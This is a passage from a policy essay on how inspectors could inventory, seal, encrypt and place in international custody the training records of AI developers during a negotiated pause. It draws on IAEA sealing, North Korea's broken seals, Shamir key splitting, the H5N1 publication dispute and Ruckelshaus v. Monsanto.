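Scher and Thiergart describe the necessary bookkeeping, which they call compute accounting, as a way to enforce limits on training. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would re-run part of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, and the operator would then show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could apply the same method to past training. If old registers showed 40 large runs and the developer had declared experiment logs for 37, the developer would have to explain the other three. Re-running a short stretch of a declared run would also expose a false configuration, because the results would not match.

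This check has two weaknesses. It needs computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", and the old registers would come from the developer itself, although electricity bills and cloud providers' invoices would offer some independent support. UNSCOM had to rely on similar indirect evidence about Iraq's biological weapons. It had a production record for only one year, so it estimated output from equipment capacity, supplies of bacterial growth medium and staff numbers, and concluded that Iraq could easily have made far more than it declared. Such estimates can show that records are probably missing, but not what they contained.

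Repository logs, which list who downloaded which code and when, are better suited to finding copies. Inspectors could trace each download to a particular laptop and ask what had happened to the files. They would lose the trail if somebody had copied the files from the laptop to another device, because the server would not have logged it. A developer could also edit the logs. In 1997 UNSCOM regularly found missing files and purged computers at the sites it inspected, and its biological team often noticed that Iraq's official reports differed from the originals kept at the sites.

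Philippe and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the editing of records. A party could publish a new signed commitment at regular intervals, each incorporating the one before, which would bind it to its whole history. If developers did this with their repository logs and chip registers now, before any agreement was in prospect, they would have little reason to leave anything out. The commitments would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. Governments could not get the same assurance retrospectively, because a commitment made after negotiations began would cover only what the developer chose to include by then.

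### People who know about a hidden copy

In recent work on verifying AI agreements, many of the promising near-term measures rely on people. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many measures and estimate how long each would take to develop. Their ratings are for AI agreements in general, and the last column of the table shows how the measures would apply to training records.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed | What it could reveal about records |
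|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | Copies hidden on purpose |
| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year | Forgotten copies, and gaps in the inventory |
| AI systems that review secret data and report only a conclusion | Medium | 1 to 4 years | Undeclared copies on machines that inspectors can reach |

Scher and Thiergart want whistleblowers to have asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand a state's surveillance. Interviews would take place in neutral locations, with similar guarantees of safety. Neither method needs new technology. Inspectors would know whom to ask, because MIRI's rules on researchers would already require governments to know who had done restricted work.

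UNSCOM's experience largely supports the high rating. Its greatest breakthrough followed a defection. It also learned from a major in Iraq's Special Republican Guard that he had hidden missile equipment, which officials had diverted from the secret destruction, at a villa near Baghdad. Interviews were useful even when Iraq had heavily coached the witnesses. But UNSCOM also reported that Iraqi experts would deny knowledge of a matter until inspectors confronted them with evidence. Interviews are therefore likely to work best after inspectors have found a gap in the logs and can ask the engineers on a particular run what happened to its records.

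Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. As an illustration, if each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and 50 people know, as they might in a secret training project, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent. If five know, it is about 10 per cent. A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and power engineers, but two people can hide a memory stick, and an engineer who keeps a private copy may be the only one who knows. Whistleblowers are therefore a much better safeguard against large-scale use of hidden records than against their existence.

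The AI reviewer in the table's last row would suit the more ordinary problem of forgotten copies. A company might let such a system search every laptop and backup if the system told inspectors only whether each file matched the inventory. Scher and Thiergart warn that both sides would have to trust the reviewer and that it would have to resist manipulation. Even an excellent reviewer could search only the devices the company gave it access to.

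Inspectors will keep finding forgotten copies whatever tools they use, and the rules for handling them will affect how many people report the ones they find. If every late discovery counted as a breach, an employee who found an old backup would have good reason to stay quiet or to erase it without a witness, as Iraq did. An agreement could instead let developers add forgotten copies to the inventory without penalty for a fixed period, then require them to explain any that turn up later. A cheating developer could abuse the amnesty by reporting a few harmless files, but it would gain little because it would still have to hide the copy that mattered.

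## Sealing records in place

Once inspectors have accepted a developer's inventory, sealing is the least drastic option. The developer keeps its property, no foreign government receives a copy, and the records are close at hand if the agreement collapses. Nobody appears to have sealed training records before, but the IAEA has sealed nuclear material since the 1960s. North Korea later cut the seals the agency had placed there.

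### From working files to a locked archive

Sealing would begin on an agreed day, when the developer would make its code repositories, experiment trackers, internal wikis and job logs read-only and publish a cryptographic commitment to their contents. Inspectors could then detect any edits made before they locked the records away. The developer would leave unsealed what people still needed during the pause, mainly the safety records and the code for permitted smaller runs.

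The developer would then copy everything else to drives with no network connection. Inspectors would have to read their sample of the files at this stage, because they could not read them afterwards. The archive should also contain the software that opens the files, since a team fifteen years later might not be able to find it.

The developer could encrypt the archive with a key that only it knows, and the inspectors could then encrypt the result with their own key. Opening the archive would require both parties, and the inspectors would learn nothing beyond what they read in their sample. They would probably divide their key among several people so that losing one share would not make the archive permanently unreadable.

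The next step is to erase the working copies from servers, laptops, backups and contractors' machines. A careful developer would first make a second archive and check that both open. Having to erase every copy makes sealing as hard to verify as destruction, because either way inspectors must trust that the developer has found them all. With sealing, though, a developer that erases too much by mistake still has the archive, and one that expects to get its records back has less reason to hide a copy as insurance.

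Finally, the drives go into a safe inside a vault. Inspectors seal the safe and the vault door, install cameras and return periodically to check them. These visits might add little to their work, because Scher and colleagues already propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips in monitored data centres, and the vault could be in one of those data centres.

### How seals and cameras work

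A seal shows whether somebody has been in, but unlike a lock, it doesn't keep people out. The simplest IAEA seal is a loop of wire with a metal cap that snaps shut over its ends. The cap has unique markings on its inner surface, which the agency records before issuing it. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire, takes the cap back to headquarters in Vienna and compares the markings with the record. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes several more elaborate devices. The agency's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* introduces a replacement for the metal cap and says the agency planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023.

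| Seal | How inspectors look for tampering | When they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap on a wire loop | Compare the markings inside the cap with the agency's record | After the cap reaches Vienna |
| New passive seal | Read patterns etched into its parts with a handheld device | During the visit |
| COBRA seal | Shine light through a fibre-optic cable, some of whose strands the seal cut at random on closing, and compare the pattern with a photograph | During the visit |
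| Electronic optical seal | Read an encrypted log of each opening, which the device keeps by sending light pulses round a fibre loop | Without a visit |
| Laser map of a weld | Scan the weld again and compare it with the first scan | During the visit |

A records vault would need electronic seals, because with passive seals alone inspectors might not discover a break-in until their next visit, and someone could copy the whole archive long before then. Inspectors could add a passive seal as a check on the electronics, much as the IAEA usually pairs COBRA seals with metal cap seals for reliability.

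Cameras in a records vault would need to take pictures more often than those in a nuclear store. IAEA cameras take still pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more. The intervals can be long in a nuclear store because moving heavy material requires a crane, which will show up in the pictures. A thief could copy records without a crane and take a large amount between pictures. For example, an ordinary hard drive that reads 200 megabytes a second can deliver 120 gigabytes in ten minutes, or about 40 million pages of plain text. The vault's cameras should therefore take a picture every second or so, and the drives should stay unplugged in a sealed container, so that nobody can copy them without opening it.

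Inspecting the seals would be a small job compared with what the IAEA already does. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field. If 15 developers each had three vaults with ten seals per vault, inspectors would have 450 seals to check, less than 2 per cent of the number the IAEA verified that year. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has drawn up such a scheme.

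An owner determined to defeat the seals is a harder problem than cost, because it is alone with the vault between inspections and its government may have laboratories capable of forgery. According to DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the IAEA worries that someone could bypass its seals and repair them, or counterfeit them. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have built a prototype from materials that "bruise" visibly when tampered with. According to a critique in Disarmament Diplomacy, the IAEA has long used seals designed for domestic security in the United States, including the metal cap, with very minor changes. In domestic use the owner wants the seal to work, but under a treaty the owner may be trying to defeat it. An AI agreement should therefore fund specialists from every party to try to defeat its seals before relying on them.

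Even a perfect seal gives inspectors less assurance about a file than about nuclear fuel, because other copies of the file may exist. An intact seal on a fuel canister shows that nobody has removed the fuel, but one on an archive shows only that nobody has opened that copy since inspectors locked it.

### North Korea's sealed fuel

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze five nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The deal, known as the Agreed Framework, also covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. Alvarez (2020), who worked on the American effort to secure the rods, recalls that securing them was "the first order of business". The Congressional Research Service (2004) estimated that they held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. American and North Korean workers packed the rods into 400 steel canisters in a deep pool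 of water, finishing in June 2000, and IAEA inspectors fitted seals.

The arrangement worked as intended for eight years. Inspectors lived at the site and relied mainly on seals, according to *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Where North Korea refused seals, inspectors visited with 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. They were confident that the five facilities had stopped operating.

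The dispute began over an activity the seals did not cover. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. North Korea later denied having such a programme. The consortium that supplied the fuel oil suspended deliveries, and North Korea cited this as its reason for lifting the freeze. The table shows what followed, based on the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's statements at the time and what North Korean officials later told American visitors.

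| Date | What North Korea did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | Asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | The IAEA's director general urged it not to act alone |
| 21–24 December | Cut most of the seals at the reactor, its fuel pool and two plants | The IAEA protested in public |
| 27 December | Ordered the inspectors out | The IAEA's board called for cooperation on 6 January |
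| Mid-January 2003 | Began extracting plutonium from the rods, by its own account | The board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February |
| End of June 2003 | Finished, by its own account | The Security Council had expressed "concern" on 9 April |
| 9 October 2006 | Reported a nuclear test | The Security Council imposed sanctions on 14 October |

The seals worked well as an alarm. The IAEA (2002) reported to its board that North Korea, in a letter of 12 December, had threatened to remove the agency's monitoring equipment if the agency did not do so itself. When North Korea broke the seals on the fuel pool, the IAEA (2002) announced it the same day. But the Security Council took 109 days from the first broken seal to express concern, by which time North Korea would have been about halfway through reprocessing the fuel rods.

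Without inspectors, outsiders could no longer track the fuel. Few people believed North Korea when it said in April 2003 that it had processed all the rods. The best evidence came from *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004), Hecker's testimony to the US Senate after an unofficial visit. His hosts let him choose a closed canister at random, and it was empty. They also showed him a glass jar of what they said was plutonium metal, but he could not confirm what it was or when they had made it.

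The response may have been weak partly because the other governments had already used their most convenient penalty. They had stopped the oil shipments over the suspected enrichment programme before North Korea touched any seals, so they could not threaten to stop them again. Negotiators of a pause agreement could avoid this by agreeing in advance on penalties reserved for a broken seal. For example, the other parties might suspend chip sales to the offender and open their own archives on the same day, without a vote.

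The case also shows that a freeze is more effective against a project that needs continuing work than against material that can be stored. North Korean officials told Hecker that in 1994 a larger reactor at Yongbyon had been within a year of completion. When he drove past it in 2004, he saw cracked concrete and corroded steel, and judged it much more than a year from completion. The freeze had done lasting damage to the reactor, but the fuel rods needed no continuing work, and North Korea said it got them out without major problems. A sealed archive is like the fuel, because the owner gets back everything it put in.

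Records would also be much quicker to use than fuel rods. North Korea says it needed three months to install equipment for making plutonium metal and more than five to process the rods. A developer that could open its own archive could copy it in hours. Copying ten terabytes, far more than its written documents would fill, would take about 14 hours from a single ordinary drive. Inspectors could not repair the damage later by resealing the archive, because the copies would remain. At Yongbyon, where resealing a building could still stop work inside it, inspectors returned in July 2007 and sealed the facilities again. North Korea had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant in 2008 and stopped cooperating altogether in 2009.

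A developer that has read its runbooks still needs chips and probably months of work to train a model, so governments alerted to the broken seal would have time to act if they wanted to. North Korea's first reported nuclear test came nearly four years after it cut the seals, and faster detection would have added very little to that time.

A government can also defeat a seal by keeping inspectors away. In February 2026 the IAEA (2026) stopped all verification in the field in Iran. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board that Iran had told it that month that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable". Inspectors cannot check whether any seals still in place there are intact. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes the agency's warning about a "loss of continuity of knowledge", meaning that inspectors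 no longer have an unbroken record of where the material has been. A one-day gap would be long enough for somebody to copy all of a developer's training records. An agreement should therefore treat a lost signal from the vault as if the vault had been opened, unless the owner readmits inspectors within hours. The vault should have backup power so that an ordinary electricity failure does not start a crisis.

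### What the second key would change

Once North Korea cut the wires on the seals, nothing else stopped it from using the fuel. A developer could likewise use an archive protected only by seals once it broke them. If the archive were also encrypted and inspectors kept a necessary key abroad, a government that broke the seals and expelled the inspectors would have drives it could not read. This would bring sealing closer to escrow, since outsiders would control part of what the owner needs to use the records.

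Because the inspectors hold the second key, an honest developer that wanted to restart after a rival's breach would have to wait for them to release it, and the rival's government might have a say in the decision. The worked cases based on Gan's model, with the same assumptions as before, give an idea of how long a wait would be tolerable.

| What the cheat does | Response window if the leader gets its archive at once | Response window if the leader waits two months |
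|---|---|---|
| Works without its archive, to avoid the alarm | 9.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Uses a hidden copy | 7.6 months | 5.6 months |

With nothing locked up, the window was 7.6 months. In this illustration, sealing therefore does no harm, and helps against a cheat with no other copy, if the honest party can open its archive promptly. A two-month wait would cancel that benefit and, against a cheat with a hidden copy, leave the honest party as badly off as if it had destroyed its records.

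Negotiators could leave out the second key and rely on the alarm alone. Each government could then open its own archive within hours, but everyone would know. A secret breakout would still be harder, because the cheating government would have to work without the archive or set off the alarm. An open breakout would be no slower than if the records had stayed on the developer's servers. I expect governments that doubt the inspectors' neutrality would prefer this version, while those that fear a sudden withdrawal would insist on the second key.

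### Keeping an archive usable

A sealed archive could also decay without its owner noticing. North Korean staff said that about half of the American canisters had leaked by the time they were opened. Drives fail too, and someone who wanted to slow a rival's restart might not object to the loss.

Some owners will ask for regular access to prevent this. North Korea insisted on running machines called mixer-settlers in its plutonium plant so that they would still work if the Agreed Framework collapsed. The GAO reported that inspectors let it run them briefly each month while they watched, but could not be sure that it kept to the limit. They planned to install sensors to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals. A developer might ask to update its training code for each new generation of chips. Updated code would speed up a breakout as much as a lawful restart, and each session would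 give staff a chance to copy files. The parties could refuse these requests and still preserve the archive, because inspectors and the owner can together copy the encrypted files to new drives without decrypting them.

Proofs of retention are a way to check for decay between visits. An advocate of preserving retired AI models has proposed them for model weights, partly to give future models a reason to trust developers. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot check that promise. Under the proposal, a developer would register a fingerprint of the weights when it stored them, then regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still held a matching file. The proof would reveal nothing about the contents. Storing a model for thirty years, with spare copies, might cost about $10,000,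 which is well under 0.1 per cent of the cost of training it, according to the proposal.

A simple version works by sampling. The developer divides the encrypted archive into blocks, commits to them all in a Merkle tree, and at each audit produces some blocks that the inspectors pick at random. The chance of missing the damage is

chance of missing damage = (1 − share of blocks damaged)^(number of blocks checked)

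If 1 per cent of the blocks are damaged, inspectors who check 460 at random will miss the damage only about 1 per cent of the time. They would probably miss a single damaged block in a million, so the developer adds redundant data at the start that it can use to rebuild a few lost blocks.

The method can also be used to check that documents are still stored, since the mathematics is the same for any file and documents are cheaper to keep than weights. Verifying what a document contains is harder. A developer could register a file full of zeros and retain it unchanged, so an auditor has to check the original. With weights, the auditor can run the model and see whether it behaves like the one customers used. A runbook can't be tested that way, so the auditor has to read it and compare it with logs of the run it describes.

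Proofs of retention show that the developer has at least one copy of the records, but a pause agreement needs evidence that it has no undeclared copies. A developer could answer the inspectors' questions from a second set of drives outside the vault, so inspectors should have the proof computed inside the vault, on equipment they have checked. They should also test the keys, because the archive is useless if one is lost. The two parties could lock a harmless test file with the same pair of keys and open it together once a year.

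Sealing can also preserve an object while the evidence about it disappears. The Agreed Framework let North Korea postpone the full check of its nuclear declaration until builders had finished much of the first new power reactor. From 1995 the IAEA warned that the chance to do the check "might be lost", partly because some radioactive isotopes that recorded the fuel's history were decaying. The IAEA never completed it. After an AI archive is sealed, download logs would similarly disappear and engineers would forget details, so inspectors should finish testing the inventory before they seal the archive, even if that delays the start of the agreement.

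Encryption can weaken with age as well. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies add that the findings don't affect the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers and pose no immediate threat to the public. But an archive might have to stay closed for decades. The parties could add newer encryption without opening the old layer, but anyone who had already copied the drives could wait for the older encryption to fail. Physical seals are therefore useful even on an archive that nobody can currently read.

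### Restrictions that outsiders cannot check

The companies applied a much weaker form of sealing to those findings. They restricted access to the results, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. The companies could take these sensible precautions at once, without a treaty, a vault or a foreign inspector.

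The companies' precautions are meant to keep attackers from learning the methods while everyone moves to safer encryption. The companies can still use the results themselves, and they argue against slowing legitimate research. Sealing under a pause is meant to stop the owner from using the records, so it doesn't matter which employees the owner allows to see them.

Outsiders also cannot verify the restriction. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the federal government has named the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. This led to speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Outsiders would not have known if the companies had lifted the restriction the following week or if an employee had kept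 a copy.

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed description of the flaw might help an attacker find it. This is less of a problem for training records, because a developer can publish the number of files it has locked away, a commitment to their contents and the date of each opening without revealing how it trains its models. A company that restricted its own records before any agreement existed could start by disclosing those facts and how many people can still open the files.

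## Placing records with an international custodian

A seal shows when an owner has opened its archive but does not stop the owner from opening it. A custodian that held the files, or a key to them, could slow a government that declared its records honestly and later changed its mind. Escrow does not help with copies that a developer has hidden.

### What the custodian would hold

In readable custody, developers deliver unencrypted files to the custodian's building, where its staff can read them. Staff could compare a runbook with the logs of the run it describes whenever a doubt arose, and could give safety researchers access. One published draft treaty would already have an international agency read the training code for proposed runs, so adding old records would be a modest change to the text. But the agency's staff would then know more about training frontier models than any single company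 does.

In encrypted custody, the developer encrypts the files before delivery and keeps the key, so the custodian cannot read them. The developer cannot reach the files while the custodian holds them. Inspectors would have to check the files first, as with sealing, and then watch the developer encrypt them. Returning the drives might take days, and a fire at the custodian's store could destroy every developer's archives at once.

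In key custody, the files stay in the developer's sealed vault and the custodian holds the second key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the custodian could release it in minutes. Inspectors' equipment would have to generate the custodian's key, because the developer could copy any key it saw.

| Design | What the custodian can read | What a thief would get from the custodian | What the owner lacks until release |
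|---|---|---|---|
| Readable custody | Everything | Every developer's methods | The files |
| Encrypted custody | Nothing | Drives that are useless without the owners' keys | The files |
| Key custody | Nothing | One of two keys, and no files | The custodian's key |

An agreement could combine designs. Safety records, which researchers would need during the pause, could go into readable custody, while runbooks and configurations stayed at home under key custody.

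### Splitting a key among several holders

An official who held the custodian's key alone could lose it, sell it or refuse to use it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. To require three holders out of five, the parties choose a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then give each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three of these points determine the parabola, and therefore the key.

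Suppose the key is 42. A computer picks two random numbers, 17 and 5, and gives holder number x the remainder after dividing by 101:

share = 42 + 17x + 5x²

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 64 | 96 | 138 | 190 | 252 |
| Share | 64 | 96 | 37 | 89 | 50 |

The computer then erases the key and the two random numbers. Any three holders can recover the key by multiplying their shares by fixed weights, which depend only on the holders' numbers. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

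3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59, and −59 + 101 = 42

Holders 3, 4 and 5 multiply their shares by the weights 10, −15 and 6. The results sum to −665, and adding 101 seven times gives 42 again. Holders 1 and 2 together know only 64 and 96. For every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one value of a third share would fit those numbers, so they have learned nothing about the key. A real scheme works the same way with much larger numbers.

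If holder 3 falsely reported 38, the three would get the wrong key, 43, and the archive would not open. The parties should therefore publish a cryptographic commitment to each share at the start, which would show who lied. Over a pause of decades, a thief might also steal one share every ten years. The holders can guard against this by replacing all five shares with new ones for the same key, because the stolen shares do not combine with the new ones.

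Requiring more shares makes a secret release harder but a lawful one easier to block. Suppose the five holders are two rival governments, the agency and two other states. One government asks for its developer's key because its rival has broken the agreement. It uses its own share, and the rival withholds its share. Assume that each of the other three holders has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful request and the same chance of secretly helping a government that wants to cheat.

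| Shares needed | Other holders the government must persuade | Chance that a lawful request fails | Chance that a cheat gets its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 3, and the rival | 100% | Practically none |

The three-of-five rule looks balanced only because the illustration gives both dangers the same odds. A government that feared a rival's secret restart more than a delay to its own would want to require four of the five holders to agree. Adding holders reduces both risks. With two more neutral states and a four-of-seven rule, each falls to about 0.9 per cent. These calculations assume that the holders decide independently, which real states seldom do. Two states that depend on the same ally for their defence may act as one, so the choice of states probably matters more than the number of holders or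 the threshold.

Under key custody, even five corrupt holders could not read a developer's files, because they would not have the developer's own key. They could only give the developer access to them early. Rival companies might find this easier to accept than any promise of confidentiality.

### Rules for releasing the records

Shamir's method controls how many holders must consent, but the agreement has to specify when they should consent. The agreement would need to cover a rival's breach, a lawful end to the pause, a withdrawal and the collapse of the agency.

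Speed matters most after a breach, because even a two-month wait for the key could cancel the benefit of locking up the records. The UN Security Council's slow response to North Korea's broken seals suggests that a political vote on whether a breach has occurred could take too long. The agreement could instead list events that an inspector can confirm, such as a broken seal on an archive or the expulsion of inspectors. Once one of these events is confirmed, holders would have to release the other parties' keys within a fixed period, for example three days, and the accused government would have no say in the release.

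Evidence of a hidden data centre would usually be more ambiguous, and releasing the records on a false alarm could end the pause, so a quick vote may be the best available rule. The draft treaty mentioned above requires two-thirds of its executive council to approve exceptions to its training ban. If the parties applied that threshold to releasing records, an accused government backed by just over a third of the council could block every release.

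The agreement also has to settle what happens if nobody replies to a request for the records. The same draft treats the agency's silence as approval for a new training run. For training records, the default should depend on the reason for the request. After a confirmed breach, silence should count as approval, because otherwise any holder could obstruct an honest party by doing nothing. At the end of a pause it should count as refusal, so that a government can't get its records back by paralysing the agency.

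The holders of key shares should not have to judge whether a restart is safe, because a few officials chosen for their neutrality would be poorly placed to do so. If a technical body reviewed the safety cases and raised the training limit in steps, the holders could release only the records relevant to each step. Developers would need to sort their archives at the start by run size, with a separate key for each group. For example, if the limit rose from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a developer would get only its records of runs up to 10^25 FLOP.

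It is harder to decide what should happen to the records when a government withdraws. If it gets its developers' records back at once, escrow is no obstacle to an open breakout. If it never gets them back, companies have a strong reason to hide a copy before the agreement starts. The MIRI draft's requirement of a year's notice could allow a compromise. The departing party would get its records at the end of that year, while the others could ask for theirs on the day it gave notice. This would give the others a head start, but one departure might then end the pause everywhere. Governments that preferred imposing sanctions to resuming development could leave their records in escrow.

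If the agency collapsed, the holders of the key shares could send every owner its key on the same day. No party would gain an advantage over the others, but a government that wanted its records back would have a motive to wreck the agency. Naming a successor in advance would remove some of that motive, and the shares could stay with states that don't depend on the agency's budget. The agreement should not have the holders erase their shares if the agency collapsed, because every archive would become unreadable by accident.

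### The bird flu papers

The last rule concerns researchers who need to read part of the archive during the pause. In 2011, the US government tried and failed to make a similar arrangement for two scientific papers.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Natural H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections had died. When the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. On 20 December 2011 the US National Institutes of Health announced that the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to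 the methods. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints that statement and others from the dispute. According to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva in February 2012. They considered a system for sharing details of H5N1 research only with selected laboratories, and asked who would run it, which laboratories would qualify, how the information would reach them securely and whether the details would stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could build it quickly enough. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), the group was unanimous about this, including the NSABB's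 chairman and a senior American health official, who did not support publishing in full.

The NSABB met again at the end of March, 100 days after the promise of secure access. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) recounts that officials told the board they had not yet identified a mechanism for providing it. The board then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's after further revision. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on".

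The missing mechanism was probably not the only reason for the reversal. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) puts more weight on new information. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* notes that the board did not rank its reasons.

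Some of the obstacles were legal. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on a later dispute over horsepox virus, explains that unpublished research of this kind falls under US export control, so a scientist would need a licence even to discuss it with someone abroad. Some countries that had supplied flu samples might also have seen restricted access as a breach of an international agreement on sharing the benefits of research. The next table compares these obstacles with the case of training records.

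| Obstacle in 2012 | Would it affect training records? |
|---|---|
| Experts could guess the missing details, because the techniques were well known | Yes for ordinary runbooks, less so for unpublished methods |
| Laboratories in many countries needed the details for their daily work | Less, because a few safety researchers could travel to a reading room |
| No agency would run the system | Not if the agreement created and funded one |
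| Export control covered unpublished results | Possibly, so the agreement should provide an exemption |
| Countries that had supplied samples expected to share the results | Less directly, though states without AI companies may also want access |

A reading room therefore looks more feasible for training records than controlled access did for the flu papers. Staff could log each visit and forbid visitors to bring devices or take copies away. Researchers could still remember what they read, which is another reason to keep configurations and efficiency methods out of the room.

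The American experience also suggests that the parties should open the reading room before they lock any records away. The policy scholar John Steinbruner saw the need for an access system about five years before the bird flu dispute, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The NSABB called for one again in March 2012, but its November report left the design to others. *Nature*'s editors decided not to redact papers or restrict access to them in future.

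*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how officials moved on to reviewing risky projects before funding them. The 2013 rules for this kind of flu research required that scientists expect to share the results broadly. In effect, officials avoided the need for restricted access by not funding research that would require it. Negotiators of a pause could not do that with training records, which already exist.

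### Libya's weapon drawings

Libya's nuclear documents are a precedent for custody. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over a weapon design. VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004) reports that an IAEA spokesman said in January 2004 that the drawings were sealed and secure. By then they were in Washington, where American experts were to open them in front of UN officials. Experts from the United States, Britain and the IAEA later analysed them, according to HeraldNet. At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, a senator said that American officials had taken more than 55,000 pounds (about 25 tonnes) of Libyan equipment and documents to the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee.

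One government supplied the storage, and an international agency took part in the opening. Under an AI agreement, a state with secure buildings could similarly store sealed drives, and the agency could make sure the host never opened them alone.

The Libyan case is a weaker guide to who should host the records. The host, the United States, had been building nuclear weapons for almost sixty years and presumably had little to learn from Libya's drawings. No government is far enough ahead in AI that a rival's training records would be worthless to it. Libya was also giving up nuclear weapons for good, so the arrangement hardly needed a rule for returning the drawings, but a pause agreement would depend on one.

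The transfer also did not deal with other copies. A former weapons inspector who had heard a briefing on the material told reporters that it raised questions about whether Iran, North Korea and perhaps others had received the same documents from Pakistani suppliers.

### Theft, rivals' secrets and compensation

A central archive would be an obvious target for spies. Anyone who broke into a readable archive would get the methods of every leading developer at once. Splitting the archive between several sites would limit the loss from one break-in but give thieves more places to try. Encryption is a better defence, because a thief would get only unreadable drives or shares of a key.

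The designs that use encryption might even make the records more secure than they are now, because locking up the working copies would leave fewer machines to attack. The records would be most at risk during the handover, when inspectors read their sample and engineers gather scattered files in one place.

Rivals might also learn each other's secrets lawfully, because an agency run by the United States and China would employ nationals of both, who would eventually go home. Laws can restrict disclosure. American pesticide law, for example, bars the Environmental Protection Agency from giving a company's test data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, and makes it a crime for officials to wrongly disclose trade secrets. But an international agency could not prosecute its former employees as a national government can. It would depend on their home governments,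 which might have received the secrets. Companies would therefore be wise to insist on keeping a key of their own.

Companies could also demand compensation. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), which arose from the same pesticide law. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the EPA. Congress then let the agency use such data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

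In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee that test data would stay confidential | No |
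| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received just compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection on published terms | No |

The court also ruled that Monsanto could seek payment but could not stop the programme. If courts treated escrow the same way, companies could not use such a claim to block a pause agreement, but the government might owe them a lot of money.

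The strength of such a claim would depend on how the government obtained the records. Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily, in return for permission to sell pesticides. An AI developer ordered to surrender its old runbooks would get nothing in exchange and could argue that it had relied on trade secret law when it wrote them. A government could try to recreate Monsanto's bargain by letting developers keep operating large data centres only if they deposited their records. But with records that already exist, it is harder to argue that the exchange was voluntary. Hattingh (2026) makes a similar point in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* about a California law that covers models released since 2022, because it is too late for companies to stay out of the market in those years.

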